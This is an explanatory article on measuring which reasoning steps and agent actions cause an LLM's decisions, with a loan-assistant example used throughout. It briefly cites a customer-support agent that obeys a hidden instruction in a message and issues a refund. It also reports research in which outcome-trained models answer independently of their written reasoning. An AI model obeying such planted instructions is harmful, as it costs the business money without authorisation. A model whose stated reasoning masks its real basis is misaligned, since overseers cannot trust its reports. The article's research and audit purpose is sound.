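$$A_{\text{LOO}}(s,a) = \frac{A(s,a)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes the step at that point. For the sentence about affordability, this formula connects the two differences calculated earlier, 0.55 and 0.92. Now suppose that, for another application, the assistant writes the same sentence 98% of the time, with the same effect on the decision. The advantage falls to 0.02, but the difference between runs with the sentence and runs without it is still 0.92.

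The advantage therefore shows where sampling decided the answer, which isn't always where the model computed it. This makes it a good measure for an applicant who wants to know why their run ended differently from others, but a poor one for a developer who wants to know how the assistant usually reaches a refusal.

### Answers that are likely from the first step

Du and colleagues also sorted responses by how the probability of a correct answer changed. They call this probability "high" if at least 32 of the 50 continuations were correct. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of responses whose probability was high at every step from 24% to 61%. Without thinking mode, this share rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. Most of the increase came from problems where the probability had never been high before. They conclude that thinking and scale help mainly because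 more problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

This is good evidence for explaining such answers by the prompt. However, the thinking-mode figure leaves out responses of more than 600 steps, which made up about 19% of the total and probably came from harder problems. Even if none of those had a high probability throughout, the share would be about 49%, still twice the figure without thinking mode.

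The definition of "high" is a bigger problem, because an assistant that approves an application 70% of the time would usually meet it, yet would refuse three in ten applicants with the same file. "Solved before the response begins" is also easy to misread. The continuations from the first step include the reasoning that follows, so a high probability there means that the model usually reasons its way to the right answer, not that it could give the answer without reasoning.

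Wrong answers were much less predictable. The wrong answer was likely from the first step in only 1% to 3% of incorrect responses without thinking mode and 12.4% with it. There is therefore more reason to study the trajectory when explaining an error than when explaining a correct answer, though the error may not come from a single step. With thinking mode on, the model reached 59% of its wrong answers gradually and only 24% through one large jump. Without it, jumps were slightly more common than gradual rises.

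### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Sampling 50 continuations from every step takes a lot of compute, so it would help to find the important steps by reading instead. Du and colleagues tested whether four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, could do this. Each model saw the problem, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and estimated that step's advantage.

The researchers scored the judges by how well they ranked consequential steps above the others, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the labels are estimates from a limited number of continuations. They estimated the realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, at about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict labels made from the other half. The best judge, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, scored 0.065,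 about a ninth of the ceiling.

Training models on the sampling results helped, but unevenly. The trained critics scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half of the ceiling, on responses with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with correct answers. One suggested explanation is that the critics may have relied on an easy clue in the wrong responses, where the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer.

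They take the results as a sign that the text contains little usable information about which steps matter in correct solutions. The judges were far weaker than today's leading models, so a stronger judge might find more. But some of the gap will probably remain, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, and a single trajectory doesn't include the alternatives.

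### Forcing an early answer

A test that uses less compute cuts the reasoning at some point and makes the model answer immediately. This shows which answer the model would give based on the reasoning so far, whereas letting it continue freely shows which answer it is likely to reach. The two answers can differ, as in the base-16 problem described earlier.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4) to answer after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and science questions. They call the sentence with the largest rise in the answer's probability the "commitment boundary". For gpt-oss-20b on one set of maths problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer abruptly.

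The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models wrote words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, even though their forced answers had become stable.

These figures can't show how often a model settles on an answer before it starts to reason, because Scalena and colleagues excluded the runs most likely to show it. They dropped every run where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every run where reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5, so every remaining run had a rise of at least 0.5. The finding that most of the rise tended to come from one sentence is still informative.

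They also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on contest problems and checked whether its answer stayed the same:

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because the model could more easily recover from damage after the boundary. When the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they removed everything after it, so the model had no correct copy to use. When they changed numbers after it, they left the earlier reasoning intact. Even so, heavy damage to the later text changed 28% of the answers, so the model doesn't ignore that text, even if the text may usually just repeat a conclusion.

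An early boundary in one run also doesn't show that other runs would settle on the same answer. The paper does offer some evidence in favour of explaining the whole distribution. Before the boundary, models often held a different answer with some confidence and later dropped it. When gpt-oss-20b attempted the same maths problem several times, the sets of temporary answers overlapped heavily, with a median similarity of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. The problem itself seems to determine many of these temporary answers, even if the random draws affect when the model drops them.

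### When an unchanged answer isn't settled

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts that models could answer without reasoning, which Scalena and colleagues left out. They forced the model to answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of reasoning. Not counting brief changes, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on only 32% of prompts. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

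The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Prompts where Qwen3-4B's answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% |
| Maths problems with a numeric answer | 23.5% |

The sample contained 1,000 prompts for each task except maths, which had 500. A larger share of maths problems would have made early decisions look less common. Stopping Qwen3-4B before it reasoned lowered its accuracy by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 points on maths problems.

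The method also records only the leading answer, which can make an open decision look settled. Suppose that a forced answer from the loan assistant is always whichever decision is more likely at that point. The next table follows two runs on the same application, one that concludes the applicant can't afford the loan and one that concludes they can:

| | Run that ends in refusal | Run that ends in approval |
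|---|---|---|
| Probability of that decision before the conclusion | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability after it | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Advantage of the conclusion | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Forced answer before any reasoning | Approve | Approve |
| Forced answer after the conclusion | Refuse | Approve |

In the second run the forced answer never changes, so the run would count as an early decision. About 60% of runs on this application would show the same pattern, even though each had a 40% chance of ending in refusal when it began. An unchanged forced answer is therefore weak evidence that the sampled reasoning didn't matter.

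Datta and colleagues provide better evidence that much of the later reasoning is unnecessary. They trained a simple classifier to read the model's activations and stop the reasoning when the answer seemed stable. This saved about 500 tokens per prompt on multiple-choice and maths questions and lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. The result supports cutting reasoning short in many cases, but it doesn't show that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began.

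### Answers that training separates from reasoning

Some models do learn to answer without using their reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including geometry and matrix puzzles, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They then cut the reasoning after each token and calculated

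$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the run's final answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning, and $T$ is the length of the full reasoning. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probabilities that is never more than 1. A score of zero means that cutting the reasoning short makes no difference to the answer.

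The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues conclude that where the score was close to zero, the answer was effectively settled before the reasoning began. A score of 0.1 alone doesn't establish this. If the probability of the answer jumped from 0 to 1 a tenth of the way through the reasoning, the score would be no higher than about 0.1, but that first tenth would have determined the answer.

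A second experiment makes their interpretation more convincing. They trained another copy of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect on the answer and was too vague for another model to follow, the two copies differed in accuracy by only about 5 points on average. On the other tasks, the copy that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. This shows that reasoning wasn't needed to learn the first group of tasks, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning model solved them the same way.

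How much the written reasoning affects the answer depends on how developers train the model. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with scores near zero and first trained the model on 64 reasoning examples from a stronger model. After the same reinforcement learning, its average score was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples. Rewarding the model for a high score also made its answers depend more on its reasoning, while accuracy stayed similar. Two models with the same refusal rates could therefore differ in whether their written reasoning affects the decision to refuse.

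### Comparing a run with a fresh start

A fresh attempt with the same total number of tokens might do as well as a run that continues from its own reasoning. In the comparison described earlier, Bulut tested 178 combinations of model and problem and found only one breakthrough that fresh attempts couldn't match. It came 896 tokens into the reasoning, where the model's success rate was 75 points higher than that of fresh attempts.

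Only 51 of the 178 combinations had room for a breakthrough partway through. In 84 of the others the model never solved the problem reliably, and in the remaining 43 it could do so from the first 16 tokens or fewer. The rate of breakthroughs where one was possible was therefore one in 51 rather than one in 178, which is still very low.

More tokens alone often explained the apparent breakthroughs. Excluding problems it could solve almost immediately, Ministral-3 3B solved none of a later group of problems in fresh attempts of 1,024 tokens, but 79% in attempts of 8,192. For the other model, Gemma-4 E4B, the share stayed at 10% to 12%. These results also affect how to interpret the commitment boundary, because Bulut argues that fresh attempts can almost always reach the same point with the same number of tokens. That hasn't been shown for the models Scalena and colleagues used.

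The result depends partly on how large an effect must be to count. Bulut required a difference of 50 points, while Du and colleagues required only 10 for a single step. In the nine exact comparisons, the model's own reasoning had a median advantage of 31 points over a fresh start. Long stretches of reasoning can thus make a real difference to the odds of an answer even when the model can still reach that answer in other ways.

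Many partial solutions were also far from settled. Bulut sampled four more continuations from each of 148 points in the reasoning where one to three of four continuations had succeeded. At 55 of these points, three to five of the eight continuations succeeded. The selection favoured uncertain cases, but the four new continuations, which played no part in it, also included both successes and failures at 58% of the points.

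### Predicting the problem or the run

Several researchers have reported that a model's activations indicate early on whether it will answer correctly, which might suggest that the outcome is settled almost from the start. Bulut tested this idea using public data in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempted each of 128 maths problems 256 times.

A classifier that read the activations after only four tokens scored 0.849 across all the problems. The score is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. When Bulut compared successful and failed runs on the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough of both, the score fell to 0.496.

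The classifier had mostly learned to tell easy problems from hard ones. At that stage the activations carried information about the chance of success, but on average almost none about which runs would succeed. Three of the 22 problems were exceptions. In two of them, the failed runs were much shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning first.

Knowing a problem's difficulty can help a lot in predicting whether a response is correct, even without access to the model's activations. In a separate set of 192,315 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at a problem predicted, with a score of 0.873, whether a given attempt was correct. For the loan assistant, the equivalent would be a classifier that identifies applications with a 40% refusal rate but can't predict which 40 of the next 100 runs will refuse. The developer would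 find this classifier useful, but a refused applicant would learn very little from it.

### Judgement tasks and larger models

Most of this evidence comes from maths problems and open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. Maths problems have one correct answer, so different lines of reasoning can lead to the same result. The findings may not carry over to tasks such as loan decisions, which may have no single correct answer.

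Du and colleagues ran one test closer to the loan case. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they had been in the wrong. They chose posts where readers had clearly judged the poster to be in the wrong. In 58% of the responses, at least one step was consequential.

They then added a sentence to each prompt saying that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. The share of responses with a consequential step fell to 15%, and the share that sided with the author rose from 37% to 95%. Consequential steps became much less common even in cases where the model had already sided with the author. One line in a prompt can therefore both change the answer and make the reasoning matter less. If only some of a bank's files include a credit officer's recommendation, the assistant's reasoning might affect its answers mainly in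 the cases without one.

The tool-choice results of Datta and colleagues suggest that models decide earlier in some practical tasks, though perhaps only because choosing from a short list of tools is easy. Their tests on harder questions show that a stable answer can still be wrong. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, accuracy was 5.2%, yet the forced answer never changed on 48.9% of the questions. The model therefore started with a wrong answer and kept it on at least 43% of the questions.

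The effect of scale is harder to predict. On a fixed set of problems, the larger models studied by Du and colleagues were more likely to have a high chance of success from the first step, and the strongest current models would probably solve most of those problems easily. But people give stronger models harder problems. A model may consistently solve last year's problems and still have an even chance of success on the ones users give it now, where a single step can decide the result.

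## Fixed or fresh randomness when attributing an agent's decision

One step can also decide the outcome for an agent, a system in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results. Suppose the loan assistant looks up an applicant's payment record, summarizes it, and then calls a tool to enter a refusal. The bank changes the summary, reruns the last step, and gets an approval. If the rerun used the same random numbers as the original, the new summary must account for the approval, but with new random numbers the assistant might have approved the loan even with the old summary.

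### Changing one step of a run

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes five ways to intervene on a step:

- `do_resample` draws the agent's action again from the same model.
- `do_action` replaces the action with one the researcher chooses.
- `do_observation` replaces the result that a tool returned.
- `do_context` edits the history the agent reads at that step.
- `do_policy` switches to a different model from that step on.

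Resampling keeps the original actions before the intervention and has the agent make every later decision again with fresh random draws. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outcomes. Shah bases attribution on resampling, which shows how much the outcome depends on the choice at the step where the intervention occurs.

Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Attributing the refund to the tool call would miss the decision that led to it.

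Fresh draws make that decision hard to find. If a researcher resamples the order lookup, the agent also decides again whether to give the refund, and this time it may decline. The lookup seems to have an effect even if it had nothing to do with the refund. Shah therefore uses a "point-of-commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. That step is the last point where deciding again could still have kept the run from failing.

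The rule found the right step in an artificial three-step model where Shah knew the answer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that Shah tested the method only on two artificial models and did not report how often a replay repeats the agent's original actions.

### Three effects of one step

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, compares this approach with one that reuses the original draws. Both start from a recorded run with outcome $y$. The researcher redraws the action $a_k$ at step $k$, which gives $a_k'$, and keeps the earlier steps. In the fresh-noise effect, the agent makes its later decisions with new random draws $u_{>k}$:

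$$E_{\text{fresh}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y \mid a_k \to a_k',\ \text{new } u_{>k}\bigr] - y.$$

In the fixed-noise effect, it decides again but reuses the draws from the recorded run:

$$E_{\text{fixed}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y \mid a_k \to a_k',\ \text{original } u_{>k}\bigr] - y.$$

In the direct effect, it doesn't decide again at all, because the researcher keeps every later action $a_{>k}$ as it was:

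$$E_{\text{direct}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y \mid a_k \to a_k',\ \text{original } a_{>k}\bigr] - y.$$

The fixed-noise effect minus the direct effect is the mediated effect, which is the part that comes from changing what the agent does later.

### A chain of four steps

Mahale's paper is a single-author draft, and its main example is an artificial agent with no language model in it. Each of the agent's four steps produces a 0 or a 1:

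1. The first step is a fair coin toss that affects nothing.
2. The second step, a retrieval, is also a fair coin toss.
3. The third step is another coin toss that affects nothing.
4. The last step, a tool call, copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call, $y = 0.5a_2 + 0.5a_4$. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and copies if the number is below 0.9. In the recorded run, the number was 0.77, the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the outcome was 1.

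With fresh noise, redrawing step 1 also redraws everything after it. The retrieval is then 1 only half the time and the average outcome is 0.5, so step 1 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.50 even though it affects nothing. Redrawing the retrieval gives the same average and score.

With fixed noise, redrawing step 1 changes nothing else, so step 1 scores 0. Redrawing the retrieval gives 1 half the time, and the outcome is still 1. The other half of the time, the retrieval becomes 0, the tool call copies it because the number is still 0.77, and the outcome is 0. The average outcome is 0.5, so the retrieval scores −0.50.

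Holding the tool call at 1, whatever the retrieval returns, isolates the retrieval's direct effect. The outcome is then 1 or 0.5, averaging 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The tool call mediates the other −0.25.

When a researcher redraws step 3 or 4, the retrieval keeps its value of 1. With fresh noise, the tool call copies that value 90% of the time, so the average outcome is 0.95 and both steps score −0.05. With fixed noise, step 3 scores 0.

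| Step | Fresh noise | Fixed noise | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that the first inert step and the retrieval have equal fresh-noise scores on every run of this chain, so no threshold can separate them.

### Why an inert step can score −0.50

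The recorded run's outcome was 1, while this agent's average is 0.5, so rerunning it from the start with fresh draws lowers the outcome on average even if nothing has changed. The same problem arises with the loan assistant. If a refusal counts as 1, new runs on the unchanged application average 0.4, so comparing them with a recorded refusal would appear to show an effect of −0.6. The earlier comparison of refusal rates, 0.4 with the line and 0.2 without it, avoided this because both rates were averages over new runs.

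*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this kind of control into a benchmark that tests whether a model can repair another agent's failed run by replacing one action. The benchmark restores the state before that action, substitutes the new one and lets the agent continue five times. From the success rate of these continuations, it subtracts the success rate of five others in which the agent repeats its original action. Canale and Soulis call the second set a placebo because it reflects the agent's chance of recovering without any repair.

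The same control corrects the fresh-noise scores in the four-step chain. Keeping step 1 and redrawing everything after it gives an average outcome of 0.5, the same as redrawing step 1 too, so its effect is 0. Keeping the retrieval at 1 gives 0.95 and redrawing it gives 0.5, so its effect is −0.45. The four scores become 0, −0.45, 0 and −0.05. Fresh-noise scores can therefore distinguish an inert step from a decisive one if the comparison runs use fresh noise too. The −0.45 is the "advantage" that Du and colleagues measure for reasoning steps, with the sign reversed.

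The fixed-noise effect has the same average. Across runs where the retrieval returned 1, the effect is −0.50 in the 90% where the tool call copies and 0 in the 10% where it reverses, which averages −0.45. The choice of noise therefore affects what a researcher can conclude about one run, but not a step's average effect.

The choice between fixed and fresh randomness also affects how many runs the researcher needs. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) compares simulated fires with and without one agent's action. Using the same random draws for the fire in both simulations leaves the expected effect the same but changes the variance of the measured effect. In 196 of 256 cases, the measured effect was the same for every shared draw.

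### When a decisive step scores zero

In the 10% of runs where the tool call reverses the retrieval, the retrieval's fixed-noise effect is zero. Suppose the retrieval returned 1 and the tool call turned it into 0, so the outcome was 0.5. If the retrieval had returned 0, the tool call would have turned it into 1 with the same random number, and the outcome would still have been 0.5. The retrieval affects the outcome in two ways, and in these runs the two effects cancel out.

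Its direct effect in these runs is still 0.25 in size, so the step matters. The fresh-noise effect is also zero, because the recorded outcome happens to equal the average. With the placebo control, the effect would still be 0.45 in size.

An exact zero requires the two routes to have equal weight. Mahale tested five other weightings and found no exact zeros. With weights of 0.6 for the retrieval and 0.4 for the tool call, the fixed-noise effect in a reversed run would have a magnitude of 0.10. An inert step always has a fixed-noise effect of zero, but a zero from one run doesn't prove the step was inert.

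Resampling also cannot measure the effect of a step that always acts the same way. If the tool call copied the retrieval every time, redrawing the call would never change its action, so all three effects would be zero, even though forcing the opposite action would lower the outcome from 1 to 0.5. Researchers should therefore report how often resampling changed the action, and use `do_action` where it never did.

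Changing one step at a time can mislead in another way. If a failure requires two steps to go wrong together, redrawing either one can prevent it, so each step looks fully responsible. Shah uses Shapley values to split the responsibility among the steps. In an artificial failure of this kind, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step received about 0.

### Two rules that select different steps

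Mahale applied Shah's point-of-commitment rule to 60 runs of the chain and also looked for the step with the largest fixed-noise effect in each run. Shah's rule selected the tool call every time, while the retrieval had the largest fixed-noise effect in 52 runs. When the tool call reverses the retrieval, the retrieval has a fixed-noise effect of zero and the tool call has one of magnitude 0.45, so both rules select the tool call, which would explain the other eight runs.

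Mahale doesn't consider either rule wrong here, because they identify different things. Shah's rule finds the last point at which the outcome could still have changed, while the largest fixed-noise effect shows which step's action made the most difference. In the loan case, a supervisor who wants to know when to intervene needs Shah's rule, while a developer looking for the source of a bad decision is more likely to need the largest fixed-noise effect.

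Shah's rule has a practical weakness, because its result may depend on the number of reruns. The tool call changes its action in only 10% of redraws, so there is a 59% chance that five reruns all match the original. The confidence interval would then include zero, and the rule could select the retrieval instead.

### Effects that pass through later steps

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) looked for such indirect effects in a real search agent. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, answered 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. The researchers deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. They set the temperature to zero, so there were no intended random draws to reuse or replace.

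One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. The agent found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It put her name in its next query, which found the party. The first passage was useful because it made that query possible.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave a model each document with the question but no search history, to see whether the document helped on its own. How much a document helped on its own was almost unrelated to how much it helped the agent (correlation −0.026 across 23,322 observations). A standard relevance score may therefore fail to identify the documents an agent depends on.

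About 36% of the documents helped the agent but not the model that read each one on its own. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn against treating this as a separate finding. Only 3.3% of documents helped on their own, so the figure would be about 36% even if the two kinds of usefulness were unrelated. The median document had no effect on the answer, the next query or the number of searches. Deleting a document also slightly improved the answers on average, so some of the measured effects may come from the agent's sensitivity to any change in what it reads. Deleting a clearly irrelevant passage would measure that sensitivity.

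Direct and mediated effects can also oppose each other. A payment record might support approval but also trigger a later check that leads to refusal. In one of Mahale's examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, so the total is +0.30. Dividing the mediated effect by the total gives 133%, which makes no sense as a share. Reporting both effects with their signs avoids the problem.

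The direct effect can also describe an unlikely situation. In the four-step chain, it keeps the tool call at 1 even when the new retrieval returns 0, though the agent would choose 1 in that case only 10% of the time. For the loan assistant, the equivalent would be changing the payment record to show no missed payments while keeping a summary that mentions two.

### Making two runs choose the same token

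Shah left the direct effect for later work, partly because it is hard to share randomness between two runs once their text differs, since their next-token probabilities then differ too. Pairing the random draws of two runs is called coupling, and a coupling is better the more often both runs choose the same token.

No method can make them agree more often than 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

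$$P(\text{same token}) \le 1 - \mathrm{TV}(p,q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

In the earlier example with a third option, removing a line changed the probabilities of refusal, referral and approval from 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The distance between the two distributions is 0.2, so the decisions with and without the line can agree at most 80% of the time.

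Inverse transform sampling, which lays the options end to end and picks one with a single random number, often falls short of this bound. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the running totals of the two sets of probabilities, the runs agree with probability

$$\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ \min(P_i, Q_i) - \max(P_{i-1}, Q_{i-1})\bigr).$$

If refusal comes first and referral second, referral covers the numbers from 0.4 to 0.6 with the line and from 0.2 to 0.4 without it. Its probability hasn't changed, but the two ranges no longer overlap because refusal has become shorter. The next table compares the methods:

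| Method | Probability of the same decision |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.36 |
| Inverse transform, referral second | 0.60 |
| Inverse transform, referral last | 0.80 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.77 |
| Maximal coupling | 0.80 |

Maximal coupling always reaches the upper bound. It keeps the original choice if that choice has become more likely. If the choice has become less likely, it keeps it with probability $q_i/p_i$ and otherwise draws from the options whose probability has risen. This requires both sets of probabilities, which a replay can compute. Gumbel-max needs only shared random numbers. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) proves that it gives the same choice under both distributions with probability at least $(1-\mathrm{TV})/(1+\mathrm{TV})$. In the paper's tests on next-token probabilities from two Gemma models,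 with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters, Gumbel-max often came close to the upper bound.

Mahale recommends maximal coupling, having tested samplers on artificial distributions rather than on a language model. At a distance of about 0.18, maximal coupling drew the same token from both distributions 82% of the time. Inverse transform did so 41% of the time in one test with 32 tokens, and only 0.4% of the time in the worst case with 100,000 tokens. These figures probably overstate how often inverse transform disagrees on real text, since Chatzi and colleagues found that its replays of Llama 3 stayed closer to the original than text generated with fresh draws.

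Any of these methods correctly estimates a step's average effect, usually in fewer runs with better coupling, but the answer for a single case can depend on the method. Suppose the assistant referred an applicant to a human, and the bank asks whether the assistant would have done so without the line. The answer is yes under maximal coupling, yes with probability 0.83 under Gumbel-max, and no under inverse transform sampling with referral second in the outcome order. To explain that applicant's decision, the bank should replay the sampler it used, even if another method keeps the runs closer together.

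### Shared noise in real models

Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, used shared noise to train search agents. After a run, their method replaces one turn with an alternative the agent could have written, then generates the later turns again with the original noise. The difference between the two outcomes becomes the credit for that turn. The search tool and the grading are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the model.

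To keep the noise aligned between runs, the method labels each random draw by its turn, its line and its position in the line, so a longer version of one turn doesn't change the draws used in the next. This matters because small changes in the next-token distributions can add up to different text. If each of 100 distributions changes by a total variation distance of at most 0.01, shared Gumbel noise guarantees only about a 14% chance of identical text. With these labels, the paired outcomes had a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.29 when each run used a single seed.

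Surio and colleagues checked the credit for 1,036 decisions by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 128 new runs per decision to estimate the true average effect. Among decisions that mattered, credit had the wrong sign 6.9% of the time with shared noise and 21.7% with an independently sampled alternative. Shared noise helped most with small effects, where fresh draws often produce a difference by chance. When a decision mattered a lot, the two runs soon diverged and sharing noise helped less.

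This is strong evidence that using shared noise makes estimating average effects more efficient. It doesn't show that the answers about individual runs are correct, because the researchers checked those answers against averages.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, applied the same idea to comparing models. The difference between two models' average scores was the same whether or not the models shared noise, but estimating it took up to 75% fewer samples when they did. The reduction was largest for similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

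How often one model beats another depends on whether they share the same noise. Suppose the bank should approve an application, and two versions of the loan assistant approve it with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. With independent draws, the first version beats the second in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of comparisons and loses in 12%. With shared Gumbel noise, it wins in 20% and never loses. The gap between its win and loss rates is 20 percentage points in both cases.

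Using shared rather than independent noise can change how models rank. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers from six Llama models to 500 questions. The full 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it tied for first place with independent noise, but the full model ranked first alone with shared noise.

The same applies to an agent's steps. Removing the line from the loan application has an average effect of 20 percentage points whether the bank uses independent draws or shared Gumbel noise. But the decisions with and without the line differ 44% of the time with independent draws and 20% of the time with shared noise. A bank that reports how often a change reverses a decision therefore has to say which it used.

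### Matching the randomness to the question

The choice depends on what someone wants to know about the changed step:

| Question | Later steps | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Would this run have ended differently? | Decide again with the original draws | The recorded outcome |
| How much does the step matter on average? | Decide again with new draws, which both versions may share | New runs with the original action |
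| Did the step matter apart from what it led to? | Keep their original actions | The recorded outcome |
| When could the outcome still have changed? | Decide again with new draws | The recorded outcome, one step at a time |

The refused applicant is asking the first question, and the developer is usually asking the second. Reusing the draws, as the first question requires, is harder for an agent than for a single response because the agent's tools may be random too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed, using a fixed script in place of the language model. They saved the environment partway through a run, restored several identical copies with the same random seed, and compared them with the original run as it continued. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of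 the time and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved state didn't record how many random numbers the program had already used, so the copies started from the wrong place in the sequence. Restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the error, and neither would checking the final result, which was the same in every case.

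Companies that use a model through another company's servers may be unable to replay a run exactly, because they don't control the random draws or the small numerical differences between runs. They can still estimate a step's average effect by running the agent many times with each version of the step. Both exact replays and fresh runs need simulated tools, because repeating a real refund, for example, would pay the customer twice.

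## What an auditor can conclude from one trajectory

Suppose a refused applicant complains, and the bank gives an outside auditor the record of that one run: the application, the assistant's reasoning and the refusal. The bank rents the model from another company, so nobody can replay the run exactly, and the auditor has to start from the transcript.

If the transcript is genuine, it proves that the assistant can refuse this application under the settings the bank used, which disproves any claim that it never does. But the auditor can't tell from the transcript how often the assistant refuses it, what caused the refusal, or whether the same thing happens with other applications, settings or model versions.

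### How much a count of runs can show

Suppose instead that the auditor chose the run before anyone knew how it would end. One refusal in one run gives an estimated refusal rate of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from 2.5% to 100%. The standard exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, sets the lower limit at the refusal rate that would produce at least this many refusals 2.5% of the time. With one run, that rate is 2.5%. The method sets the upper limit in the same way, using the probability of this many refusals or fewer.

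| Result | 95% interval for the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 1 refusal in 1 run | 0.025 to 1 |
| 4 in 10 | 0.12 to 0.74 |
| 40 in 100 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 400 in 1,000 | 0.37 to 0.43 |
| 0 in 100 | 0 to 0.036 |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0 to 0.0037 |

An event that never appears in a test may still be possible. If $n$ runs all end without it, the highest rate $p$ that the auditor can't rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

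$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx 3/n.$$

After 100 clean runs, the event could still happen in up to about 3% of runs. (The table gives 0.036 because a two-sided interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05.) Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs.

These intervals assume that the auditor fixed the number of runs in advance. An auditor who reruns the prompt until a refusal appears, then reports one refusal in $n$ runs, will overstate the rate. If the true rate is 1%, these estimates average 4.7%. The UK AI Security Institute has released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. This saves computing time, but the auditor has to report the stopping rule along with the count.

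An auditor also has to choose runs that can test the claim. Running each of 100 applications once measures only the average refusal rate. A rate of 0.4 could mean that every applicant faces a 40% risk of refusal, or that the assistant always refuses the same 40 applicants and accepts the other 60.

### Incidents are not random samples

Auditors usually examine a run because it harmed somebody or somebody complained, rather than picking one at random. In that case the lower limit of 0.025 no longer applies, because a run chosen for ending in refusal ends in refusal whatever the refusal rate is.

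If an event has probability $p$ in each of $N$ independent runs, it happens at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. A system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving in each run therefore has a more than 99.99% chance of misbehaving at least once in 100,000 runs. The transcript of that misbehavior could look exactly like one from a system that misbehaves half the time.

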